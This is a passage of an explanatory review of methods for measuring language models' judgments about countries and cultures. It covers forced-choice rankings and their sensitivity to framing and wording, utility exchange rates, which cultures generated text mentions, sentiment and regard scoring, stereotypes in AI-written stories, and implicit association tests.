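The new questions avoid nostalgebraist's main objection, because they are directly about what the model favours and do not present it with news. But they concern a country's influence, which mostly means the influence of its government, so a model could rank Russia or Iran low because of their foreign policy and still choose to save Russian or Iranian lives first. The rankings are therefore evidence about political judgments, but provide little evidence about how a model regards a country's people or its music.

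The Center for AI Safety turned off the models' extended reasoning, though each model still wrote a short reason before choosing. Given what Mazeika said about reasoning, the rankings might be different with extended reasoning turned on. A short reason written just before a choice may also only justify an answer that was already likely.

The dashboard also drops refusals, whereas Kerche and colleagues group them with ties. Suppose that in ten comparisons involving one country, a model picks the country six times, picks the opponent twice and refuses twice. The dashboard would count six wins out of eight, or 75%. If refusals counted as ties, each worth half a win, the country would score seven out of ten, or 70%. That difference is small, but it grows if a model refuses mainly when a comparison is sensitive, because the ranking then leaves out those cases.

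The model answers each question once in each order, so a pair of countries can only split 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2 on that question. An Elo gap of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, which two answers can't confirm or refute, so the scores depend on each country's results against all the others. The questions also contain no quantities, so nobody can convert the scores into exchange rates, even though the dashboard's data files have "exchange rates" in their names. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the model picks the higher country, not that it values that country ten times as much.

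## Repeat tests: whether the rankings survive a change of wording or task

If a language model generally favours France over Chad, that preference should appear across different wordings and tasks. Kerche and colleagues found stable answers to questions repeated word for word, but people seldom ask a model such questions directly. They ask for a school essay or a social media post, and the comparison comes up as part of that task.

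A model's answer can change for three reasons. Noise is variation between runs of an identical prompt, which occurs because a model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random. Sensitivity to wording means that the answer changes when the same question is put differently, such as with a synonym or a different order of options. Dependence on context means that the answer changes with the deployment context, the larger task that the question is part of. For example, a model might name Brazil in a travel video and Switzerland in an essay.

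Repeating a prompt many times averages out random variation between outputs, and trying many wordings averages out the effects of wording. Averaging over contexts is less useful, because someone who asks for a news article gets the judgment the model expresses in news articles rather than the average across contexts.

It is easy to mistake random variation in a model's answers for sensitivity to wording. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight models on 200 statements of stereotypes. When they sent the same question three times, the answer varied for 6.3% of the combinations of model and statement. When they sent three equivalent questions, it varied for 10.5%. Wording probably accounts for less than half of that 10.5%, but without the identical repeats they might have attributed all of it to wording. Changing the type of task affected comparisons between models more than rewording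 did, and reversed which model looked more biased in 9 of the 28 pairs.

### The same choice in five writing tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of context, with over 1.2 million choices from five models: two sizes of Meta's Llama, the Chinese model Qwen3, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made each choice in one of five framings. In four, they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). In the neutral framing, they got only the question. The models could write up to 768 tokens (small pieces of text) before choosing.

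For the country rankings, Trhlik and colleagues used six questions and 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. Four questions asked for subjective judgments about which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, have fairly objective answers. The researchers presented every pair of countries 20 times in each order and set aside the roughly 20% of choices that changed with the order.

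They then compared every pair of framings for each model and question, 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, ranging from 15 of 60 for the smaller Llama to 33 of 60 for Claude. To check whether this was more than ordinary instability, they also reworded the prompts and varied the temperature for the larger Llama. Rewording made a significant difference in 10% of cases (3 of 30) and temperature in 5% (8 of 150), compared with 37% (22 of 60) for framing.

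A test at this threshold gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so the temperature result is what chance would produce. Three cells out of 30 isn't clearly more than chance would produce either. A second test, which corrects for the number of comparisons, did find a small effect of wording. In that test, 8.9% of countries' ranks changed significantly when the wording changed, compared with 35.6% when the context changed.

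These percentages count statistically detectable differences, which may be tiny. On life expectancy, six of Claude's ten comparisons between framings were significant. Yet within each of 104 of the 105 country pairs, every choice that passed the order check was for the same country, whatever the framing, so all six significant results must come from the remaining pair, the United States and Saudi Arabia.

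The gap between North and South is a better guide to size. Trhlik and colleagues subtract the average rank of the northern countries from that of the southern ones, so a positive number favours the North. A gap of 7.5 would put all seven northern countries above all eight southern ones. For the larger Llama, the gaps on the subjective questions were:

| Framing | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
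| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

New wording moved the gap by at most a third of a place, while switching from the neutral question to a vlog framing cut it by two places. Across all five models, the gap moved by an average of 1.9 places on subjective questions and 0.4 on objective ones. Every model gave more northern results than its own average under the neutral framing, and more southern ones under the vlog framing. A researcher who asks only the neutral question therefore measures a model near the northern end of its range. The original country rankings used that kind of question, although Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini itself.

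The direction of the lean also depends on the model. On the subjective questions, Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the Global South, although their developers are French, Chinese and American. This doesn't refute the earlier finding that GPT-4o-mini favours rich countries, because none of the four questions is about intelligence, and GPT-4o-mini also put Costa Rica first for vibes. An average for the whole South also hides large differences between countries. On vibes, Claude preferred Brazil to each of the other 14 countries, but it preferred China only to Saudi Arabia, which lost every comparison.

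The effect of context might have come from letting the model write before it chose, since the earlier studies required an immediate answer. Trhlik and colleagues checked this by making the larger Llama answer immediately. The number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, although the north–south gap moved less. The model's answers had become more consistent within each framing, which makes small differences between framings easier to detect.

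### Larger changes of format

The rewording in that study was mild, such as changing "writing" a Reddit post to "composing" one in the prompt. Other researchers have changed the format of the question more and found larger effects, mostly in surveys of which culture's values a model's answers reflect.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

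The models also judged 600 pairs of cover letters. Each pair consisted of two versions of the same letter rewritten by GPT-4o, for example an individualist and a collectivist one. Preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when the models had to give reasons first, and on three when they rated letters one at a time instead of side by side. Giving the model the role of hiring manager, career coach or job applicant also affected preferences on three. The set of three dimensions was different each time.

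Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured noise and wording separately. They asked 12 models ten questions that sociologists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. For model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated

$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten runs of one prompt plus the standard deviation over 30 wordings. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated, and in those cases the test can't reliably tell the model from the others. The ratio can be high even when the model's answers vary little, because it also rises when all the models give similar answers.

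When the instructions became friendly or combative, one Mistral model moved by up to 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between actual countries, while one Qwen model moved by at most 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its reference answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Although exact positions changed, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place stayed in the half of the map associated with self-expression, where Western countries tend to be.

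Randomness settings can matter more than they did for Llama's country choices. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* tested an older Mistral model that reasoned before answering. The model's average squared distance from American survey answers was 0.022 when it picked words partly at random, and 0.188 when it always picked the most probable word. For comparison, the distance between Germany and Iran is 0.069. Depending on the setting, a researcher could therefore conclude that the model is very similar to Americans or very different from them.

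Some rankings are more stable. Di and colleagues had models rate people from 34 Chinese regions, first with prompts in Chinese and then in English. Unlike most of the survey answers, these ratings are judgments of groups. The Chinese and English rankings correlated at 0.75 or more for every model, and above 0.90 for GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of competence. GLM-5.2 gave lower scores in English but kept much the same order.

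### Utilities, exchange rates and the position of zero

Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether context changes the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to choices between outcomes. They used 50 outcomes, including a nuclear war, gaining or owing money, saving 100 cats, and averting one death in each of seven world regions. They presented every pair ten times in each order under all five framings.

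The rankings of the 50 outcomes under different framings had an average correlation of 0.96, partly because the list, like the original one, includes extreme outcomes such as a mass extinction. Among the outcomes about human life, the average was 0.88, and the lowest correlation between two framings was 0.71. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog framing and for none in the others.

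Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they compared the largest and smallest rates across the five framings. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. This figure was lowest for the smaller Llama model, at 1.69, and highest for Claude, at 3.68.

A ratio of utilities depends on where zero is. Choices reveal only differences between utilities, so adding the same constant $c$ to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The ratio, however, becomes

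$$\frac{\mu_A+c}{\mu_B+c}.$$

As an invented example, suppose averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving a sum of money has a utility of 1.

| Constant added | Averting a death | Receiving the money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |

All three rows describe the same choices. Temperature has the same problem: 20°C is twice 10°C, but 68°F is not twice 50°F.

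Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every framing. This is sensible because it gives gains and losses a common starting point, but it has two side effects. First, outcomes that are barely better or worse than no change have utilities near zero, so dividing by them produces huge ratios. This probably explains why a tenth of the pairs shifted by a factor of about 22 or more. Second, a framing that changes only how the model rates "no change" will alter the ratios between all the other outcomes. Mistral did rank "no change" much lower when writing for Reddit.

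The exchange rates between lives in *Utility Engineering* don't have this weakness, because they depend on the difference between two utility curves, so a constant added to both cancels out. The 2.47 therefore doesn't measure how much the ratio between Nigerian and American lives would change. Trhlik and colleagues couldn't have calculated that, because all their outcomes about human life involve a single death or a single year of life.

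The 2.47 also has no baseline, because the tests of wording and temperature covered only the country choices. Part of it must be estimation error. When Qwen had to answer without writing anything first, as the models did in the original study, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Context still matters in that setup, but its effect is much smaller than 2.47.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues tested the rankings of lives more directly. They paired the 11 countries from the original test and asked GPT-4o to rate whether it would rather save a person from one country or the other. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

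This is hard to reconcile with the exchange rates. A model that valued one Nigerian as much as 20 Americans should easily choose between one of each. But the midpoint may not be the model's true opinion either, since post-training may have taught GPT-4o that equality is the acceptable answer whenever a scale permits it. The forced answers don't look like pure guesswork, because guesses would have given the countries roughly equal averages, though with only three repeats, some of the spread could be chance.

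Many other models use a neutral option when they have one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. Leaving out the neutral answers raised the correlation between the largest Llama 3.1 model's ranking of the values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas had neutral options too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made so few decisive choices.

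If comparisons of countries work the same way, forced-choice results mix some real preferences with many answers the model gives only because it has to choose.

### No settled judgment, or judgments that depend on context

These results could mean that a model has no settled judgment about most of these matters and produces an answer to suit the format. They could also mean that it has judgments, but different ones for different tasks.

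GPT-4o chose "No preference", and a fifth of country choices changed with the order of the options. Both findings support the idea that there is no settled judgment. Khan and colleagues lean towards this view, describing the outputs as "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

But all five of Trhlik and colleagues' models moved towards the South in a vlog, and a model without any judgments should not shift in a predictable direction. Llama's pattern also held when the wording changed. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found similar regularity in three models' agreement with pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements. The balance differed between languages, but the languages fell into broadly the same order for all three models. In *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), presenting the same material from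 an outsider's point of view changed how often models chose stereotypes by up to 13 percentage points.

A model's rankings can change with context even if its preferences stay the same. Vlogs about vibes are more likely to celebrate Brazil than Switzerland, and a model that has learned this will write them that way. Similarly, a freelance journalist might praise different places in a travel magazine and a business newspaper without having changed her mind. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants.

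The best interpretation seems to depend on the question. Models answer consistently about nuclear war and mostly do so about life expectancy. Their answers about vibes and culture are predictable if the task is known. GPT-4o shows at most a weak preference for one life over another, which appears when it can't decline to choose. An experiment could further distinguish the interpretations by combining the two designs, with a neutral option in each writing task. If the models chose that option everywhere, the shifts between tasks would look like a product of forced choice. If they still gave decisive answers that differed between a vlog and an essay, that would be evidence that their judgments do depend on context.

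The distinction matters less to users, because someone who asks for a vlog script gets the lean the model shows in vlog scripts, regardless of how it would respond in other tasks.

### What a careful report should state

A report on a model's judgments should include the exact prompt, with any instructions before the question, the order of the options and whether ties were possible. It should also state the language, the temperature, the model version, the date, and whether the model reasoned before answering. Each of these except the date has changed results in at least one study. The date matters because companies can update a model without changing its name.

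Studies should report both the number of repeats and the spread of the answers. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), many runs of one prompt about gay people's interests scored between 0 and 0.6, a moderate stereotype, but two runs scored −1. Either of those two runs alone would have reversed the conclusion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* recommends dozens of samples. Spreading the samples over many prompts is better still. With the same number of questions, Gan and colleagues found an average error of 10.6 points when they used one template and 1.9 when they drew templates at random.

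Researchers should count refusals separately from answers and report them by topic. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts. Treating those refusals as identical answers would have made the model look perfectly reliable on both topics. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also distort the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced a question about how important God is with one about "the role of God", the median noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

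Researchers should limit their claims to the contexts they tested. If they tried only the plain question, they can describe only the model's answers to plain questions. To describe the model in general, they need to use several tasks and should report each separately. Khan and colleagues add that researchers should register their design in advance, as many social scientists do, and invite others to try to overturn the result. Otherwise, researchers can too easily try several formats and publish the one with the most striking ranking.

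In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o-mini ranked France first for bread when it had to answer a plain English question by naming one of two countries, at a temperature of 0.1. By the standards above, that result is too narrow to support the claim that "ChatGPT thinks France has the best bread."

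## Open-ended text: which cultures a model mentions and how it describes them

Ratings and forced choices both require the model to make a judgment. Even the vlog scripts and school essays in Trhlik and colleagues' tests had to end by choosing a country. Most requests for text, such as a bedtime story or an explanation of wedding customs, don't call for a comparison, and the model may mention any country or none.

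Researchers look at which groups open-ended text mentions (selection) and how favourably it describes them (tone). Neither proves a value judgment by itself. A model may mention Japan often because English-language writing covers Japanese customs in detail, and it may mention another country often only as an example of corruption. A story set in a country at war will probably be sad whatever the model's stance toward its people, and a model might praise Peru whenever a prompt names it yet never mention Peru otherwise. The evidence for an implicit stance is stronger when a model both rarely mentions a group and describes it unfavourably, and when facts about the group explain neither pattern.

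### Which countries models mention unprompted

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, studied which cultures models mention. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from festivals to labour, with help from GPT-5.1, and removed accidental references to places by hand. One question asks which sacred texts people study "(in region/place)", so the model has to supply the place. They put the questions in 24 languages to eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, for 10,560 answers per language. They then used GPT-4o-mini to list up to five places mentioned in each answer.

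On average, 66% of the models' answers mentioned a country where the language of the prompt is official. The share was lowest for English, at 31%, and highest for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, at 83%. Much of this tendency is sensible, since a person who asks about food in Bengali may well want to hear about food in Bangladesh or India.

Excluding those home countries, every model mentioned either Japan or the United States most often. Japan appeared in an average of 577 answers per language and the United States in 414, followed by India (197), China (170) and France (153). Even in English, where the United States counts as a home country, Japan appeared in more answers (2,893) than the United States did (2,028).

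"Obsessed" is a little strong, though. The averages overstate Japan's lead over the United States, because they include English answers for Japan but not for the United States. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan averages 471 and the United States 399, and each leads in 11 languages. For example, Japan is well ahead in Chinese and Russian, and the United States in Korean and Swahili. Both countries still lead nearly all others.

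This result seems inconsistent with Kruspe's "Top 100" lists, in which Asian musicians hardly appeared. Those lists partly measured fame, whereas a question about customs calls for a vivid example, and the models may mention Japan often because it is a convenient one. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't score tone, so their counts can't show whether the answers treat Japanese customs as better than other customs.

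The amount of text available in a language also seems to affect how many different places models mention. The average model mentioned 157 places in English but 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, the number of places had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl. Some of the difference between languages comes from failed answers, since 31% of the answers in Hausa named no place.

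Whether a model mentions a country too often or too rarely depends on the baseline used for comparison, and choosing that baseline is a value judgment. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) measures concentration against an even split among 22 countries, or about 4.5% each. By that standard, Greece should get as many mentions as China, which has more than a hundred times as many people. If mentions followed population instead, India and China would together get about a third of them, and most users would find the output repetitive.

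### Mentions before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight open models with their base versions, in English only. The table gives the average number of answers, out of 1,320, that mentioned each country. The last two columns leave out questions for which the model gave no usable place. There were 243 of these on average for the base models and 13 after post-training.

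| Country | Base | Post-trained | Base, % of usable answers | Post-trained, % of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| United States | 299 | 343 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| India | 146 | 92 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| China | 70 | 97 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Mexico | 34 | 14 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Russia | 26 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Mentions of Japan rose after post-training in all eight models that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied, which supports their conclusion that post-training sharply increases them. They conclude the same about the United States, but mentions of it rose in four models and fell in four, and fell slightly as a share of usable answers. They also describe mentions of China as declining, which is true of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. In the three Qwen models, which are Chinese, mentions of China rose several times over (from 32 to 310 in the smallest), so post-training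 didn't shift every model towards the same countries.

The OLMo developers also release an intermediate version of each model, made after supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. Most of the change had happened by then. In OLMo 3 7B, the number of answers mentioning Japan rose from 35 in the base model to 395 after fine-tuning and 478 in the final version. In OLMo 2 7B, the number mentioning the United States rose the most, from 97 to 520 and then 566, while the number mentioning Japan rose only from 64 to 130 and then 163.

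To get answers from the base versions, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put four sample questions with answers in the prompt. Two of these named a country, and the researchers discarded replies that merely repeated those countries. The samples could still have affected which places came up, so they gave the same prompt to three post-trained OLMo models. Japan and the United States still came up often. The prompt therefore probably isn't the main cause, although the exact size of the change is uncertain.

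### Sentiment and regard

The usual way to score tone is sentiment analysis, in which a program rates a text as positive, neutral or negative. Simple programs look up words in a list and add up their scores. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, showed that sentiment is a poor measure of how a text treats a group. Two popular programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, because none of its words is emotional. Sheng and colleagues therefore proposed measuring regard, which is how highly a text makes readers think of the group it describes. In "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", the sentiment is negative but the regard is positive.

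Researchers gave two early models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and one from Google, openings such as "The gay person was known for" to complete. Three people labelled each of 360 completions for sentiment and for regard, meaning how much respect the sentence implies for the group. They saw "XYZ" in place of the group's name so that their opinions of the group couldn't affect the labels. The sentiment and regard labels had a rank correlation of 0.95 on sentences about reputation, but only 0.70 on sentences about jobs, since people describe jobs in neutral words but don't respect all jobs equally.

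Sheng and colleagues then trained a program to score regard and ran it on 500 completions for each group and type of sentence. GPT-2's text showed more negative regard for Black people than for white people, and for gay people than for straight people, in sentences about both reputation and jobs. It showed more negative regard for women than for men in sentences about jobs, but the reverse was true for reputation. However, they had trained the program on just 212 sentences, and it was right about 79% of the time on only 30 test sentences, so its true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower.

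Regard is an improvement, but it still puts everything on one scale from bad to good. Consider two invented descriptions:

- "Danes are brilliant and inventive people."
- "Ghanaians are cheerful and grateful people."

Suppose a program scores sentiment as the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the length. Each sentence has six words, two of them positive and none negative, so both score $(2-0)/6\approx0.33$. Regard is also positive for both. Neither measure shows that the sentences present the Danes as more competent and the Ghanaians as warmer. A reader who needed an engineer would choose the Dane, while one who wanted pleasant company might prefer the Ghanaian. Both measures also miss the hint in "grateful" that somebody else did the Ghanaians a favour.

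To detect this, researchers have to count kinds of praise separately. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, compare how often a category $C$ of words, such as words about intellect, appears in stories about two groups $g_1$ and $g_2$:

$$S_C=\ln\frac{P(C\mid g_1)}{P(C\mid g_2)}.$$

If words about intellect make up 20% of the descriptions of one group and 10% of the other, the score is $\ln(20/10) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Equal shares give zero. One study used this score to compare descriptions of boys and girls in about 350,000 children's stories, which three small open models wrote in eight languages. The prompts also varied the child's nationality, religion and social class. In every language, the two larger models used more words about caring and community for girls than for boys.

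A separate comparison of individual words showed a case of unequal praise in stories written by Qwen3 8B. "Diligent" appeared unusually often in stories about working-class families, and "creative" appeared unusually often in stories about wealthy families. Both words are compliments, but most people would associate them with different jobs.

A model can score near zero without being fair. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored close to zero in every category, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to its limited vocabulary. It described boys and girls with the same few generic adjectives.

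### Hardship in stories about poorer countries

Language models now write such cheerful stories that scoring them as positive or negative reveals little. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) collected about 200,000 stories from five models, using prompts such as "Write a story of a family from [Location]" for places in 190 countries. They used GPT-4 to label the emotions in the stories. About 99% of the stories expressed some joy, but hardship appeared in 20% of those set in North America and 47% of those set in Sub-Saharan Africa. The North American stories also named about twice as many places.

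Poverty is more common in Niger than in Canada, so a story about a struggling family in Niger isn't obviously biased. It also doesn't necessarily show low regard for the family, since the heroes of hardship stories are often admirable. The models would seem biased if they wrote about hardship more often than the facts or local writers' own fiction would suggest, but Bhagat and colleagues don't make that comparison.

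They suspect that the training data contains too little text about poor countries. Their figures support this explanation better for the dullness of the stories than for the hardship in them. The distinctiveness of stories about a country correlated more strongly with how often the country appears in a large public collection of training text (0.27 to 0.41) than with its income per person (0.08 to 0.28). Hardship correlated more strongly with income (−0.38 to −0.54) than with how often the country appears (−0.13 to −0.20). The models apparently write generic stories about countries that seldom appear in their training data, and sad stories about poor countries.

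### One story with local details

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a story's plot changes with the nationality of the children it is written for, or only its names and props. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote five children's stories for every combination of 125 topics and 193 nationalities, a total of 120,625 stories per model.

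Researchers first trained a program to guess the nationality from a model's text, and it was almost always right for GPT-4o-mini. They then removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality, a few at a time. The program did no better than chance once they had removed 11% of the vocabulary for GPT-4o-mini, and between 9% and 17% for the other models. The words "there lived a young boy named" appeared for all 193 nationalities, followed by Timmy for America, Liwei for China and Arjun for India.

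This test is not decisive because the program was trained on complete stories, where it could get the answer from names without learning subtler clues. A program trained on the stripped stories might have found them.

Bhatt and colleagues also counted the four-word sequences shared by pairs of stories on the same topic. With the local words removed, GPT-4o-mini's stories for different nationalities overlapped 83% as much as its stories for the same nationality. This suggests that a small national difference remains in the wording. The overlap is only about 2% of sequences in both cases, so the models don't copy out one fixed text. Counting word sequences can't show whether two stories with different wording have the same plot.

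*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examines the plots of 11,800 stories by GPT-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt asked for a "potential" story of each nationality. One plot recurs throughout, in which the main character resolves a small problem by reconnecting with tradition and the community. The model wrote this plot for rich and poor countries alike, so the plot alone doesn't rank any country above another. Its recurrence is odd, though, because these countries have very different literatures.

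### Praise that keeps a culture in the past

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that stories about non-Western children emphasize heritage, tradition and family more than stories about Western children do. Kruspe's ratings for tradition showed a similar pattern. This emphasis isn't hostile, and a sentiment program would score a story about a wise grandmother and an ancient festival very highly.

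Such stories are a problem because of what they leave out. If Kenyan children in the stories learn drumming from their elders while Canadian children build robots, readers get the impression that Canadians make new things and Kenyans preserve old ones. Each story can be accurate, since Kenyan elders do teach drumming, but the pattern across the stories resembles the condescending praise that Charles Taylor objected to.

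Viewpoint can have a similar effect. *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) uses 4,000 prompts for interview scripts set in ten cultures to examine whether the model writes as an insider or an outsider. An interviewer who asks a chef to explain "your fascinating customs" is being polite, but also treats their own customs as the norm. As with heritage, an outsider's viewpoint is a sign of distance, which can accompany admiration.

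Models can stereotype a culture in fiction even when they have much of the relevant knowledge about it. *TALES* (2025) asked 108 annotators from 71 regions of India to mark errors in stories about their own cultures, written by six models in English and 13 Indian languages. The annotators found misrepresentations in every model's stories, most often of social practices, norms and food, and found more for lesser-known regions. When the researchers turned the marked passages into plain questions, the models answered with surprisingly high accuracy.

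### Scorers with judgments of their own

People can't read 350,000 stories, so these studies use programs to score the text, and many of the programs are themselves language models. This matters less for tasks that take little judgment, such as listing the countries in an answer. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues checked 264 of GPT-4o-mini's lists of countries and regions by hand and found that 95% were right overall, but only 86% of those in Basque. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the eight models tested, but it's hard to see how that could have created Japan's lead.

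Emotions are harder to score. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) told models to answer as people of various nationalities. The models assigned shame, fear and joy unevenly across regions, often in ways that didn't match human responses. A model that does this when writing may also do it when scoring. For example, GPT-4 may label an ordinary setback as hardship in a story set in Somalia but not in one set in Seattle. Some of the gap between 20% and 47% could therefore come from the scorer, and rescoring the stories with the place names removed would show how much.

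Sheng and colleagues removed group names from the text they showed their human labellers, which can hide condescension. "XYZ is very articulate" reads as simple praise, but many Americans find the same sentence condescending when it describes a Black politician. Scorers need to know the group to detect this, but knowing it may also let their own prejudices affect the scores.

Using tools built for other purposes brings other problems. The emotion program in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* was trained on tweets, which are short and seldom contain a plot, and the paper says that a program trained on stories would have been better. Ouyang and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to extract traits and settings from the stories. Two graduate students checked 800 of the extractions and judged 85.6% at least partly supported by the text, but they relied on translation software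 for languages they didn't know. The check also can't detect traits that the model missed.

Bhatt and colleagues' finding of offensive stereotypes in stories shows how little evidence such a measure can rest on. They compared each nationality's typical words with a published list of stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. Words from the list appeared for 61 countries. On average, the matches were harmless or neutral for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mostly in Africa and West Asia.

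In GPT-4o-mini's stories, though, fewer than 2% of the typical words for any country matched the list of stereotypes, so the average for a country like Tunisia may depend on a handful of words. The method also counts a word as a stereotype even in a story that rejects the stereotype. Language models proposed the candidate stereotypes, and people from the countries concerned confirmed which ones they recognised. This guards against invented stereotypes, but the list may still omit real ones.

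Researchers have begun to test the scorers as well. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether a model acting as judge can spot cultural errors, using 1,050 pairs of requests and replies about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and the local languages. Cultural errors are easier to settle than tone, because a person from Bangladesh can say whether a dish belongs at a wedding there. Human readers are the only standard for regard, and they disagree. Sheng and colleagues' labellers reached a rank correlation of 0.80 with one another when labelling single sentences with the group's name hidden.

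## Indirect tests: associations and matched pairs

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4, when asked directly, disagrees with prejudiced statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But they also had it invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and asked which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to choose Julia for weddings and Ben for management.

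Post-training can produce this combination because a rater wouldn't mark down a reply as insulting for giving Ben the management workshop. The lean appears only when replies about many couples are counted. Researchers look for such leans with two kinds of indirect test. An association test asks the model to pair words, which doesn't look like a request for an opinion. A matched-pair test changes only the cue to a person's group and compares the model's two separate replies.

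### The Implicit Association Test and what it predicts

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people, who may report no prejudice in a survey and still treat groups differently. The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures reaction times instead of opinions. In the version about race, a participant sorts faces and words as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and black faces share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a score indicating a stronger association between white people and pleasant things.

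Researchers dispute whether the score predicts behaviour. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compares the score with 250 other measures of people's attitudes and conduct. The test reliably predicted about 60% of them, but the average correlation was 0.079, so the score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a typical measure (0.079² ≈ 0.006). Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that nobody has shown that the test measures anything different from what people say about themselves, or that it adds useful predictions.

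Defenders have some evidence too. In *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, adding the race test to questionnaires improved predictions, though a score one standard deviation higher went with only 0.12 standard deviations more of the outcome. Greenwald and colleagues reply that small effects can matter a great deal across a society. But *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* warns against using the test to label individuals as racist or sexist, because the same person's score changes too much from one sitting to the next.

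People also disagree about what an association is. The traditional view is that it reveals a private attitude. A rival view has gained ground, according to Apsel and Jones (2026) in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. It holds that people pick up associations from whatever occurs together around them, regardless of what they believe. If the rival view is right, the test is a worse measure of personal prejudice but is easier to apply to language models, which learn from the words that occur together in text.

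### Word vectors

The first version for computers tested word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. An algorithm calculates each word's vector from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with the cosine similarity between vectors and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test.

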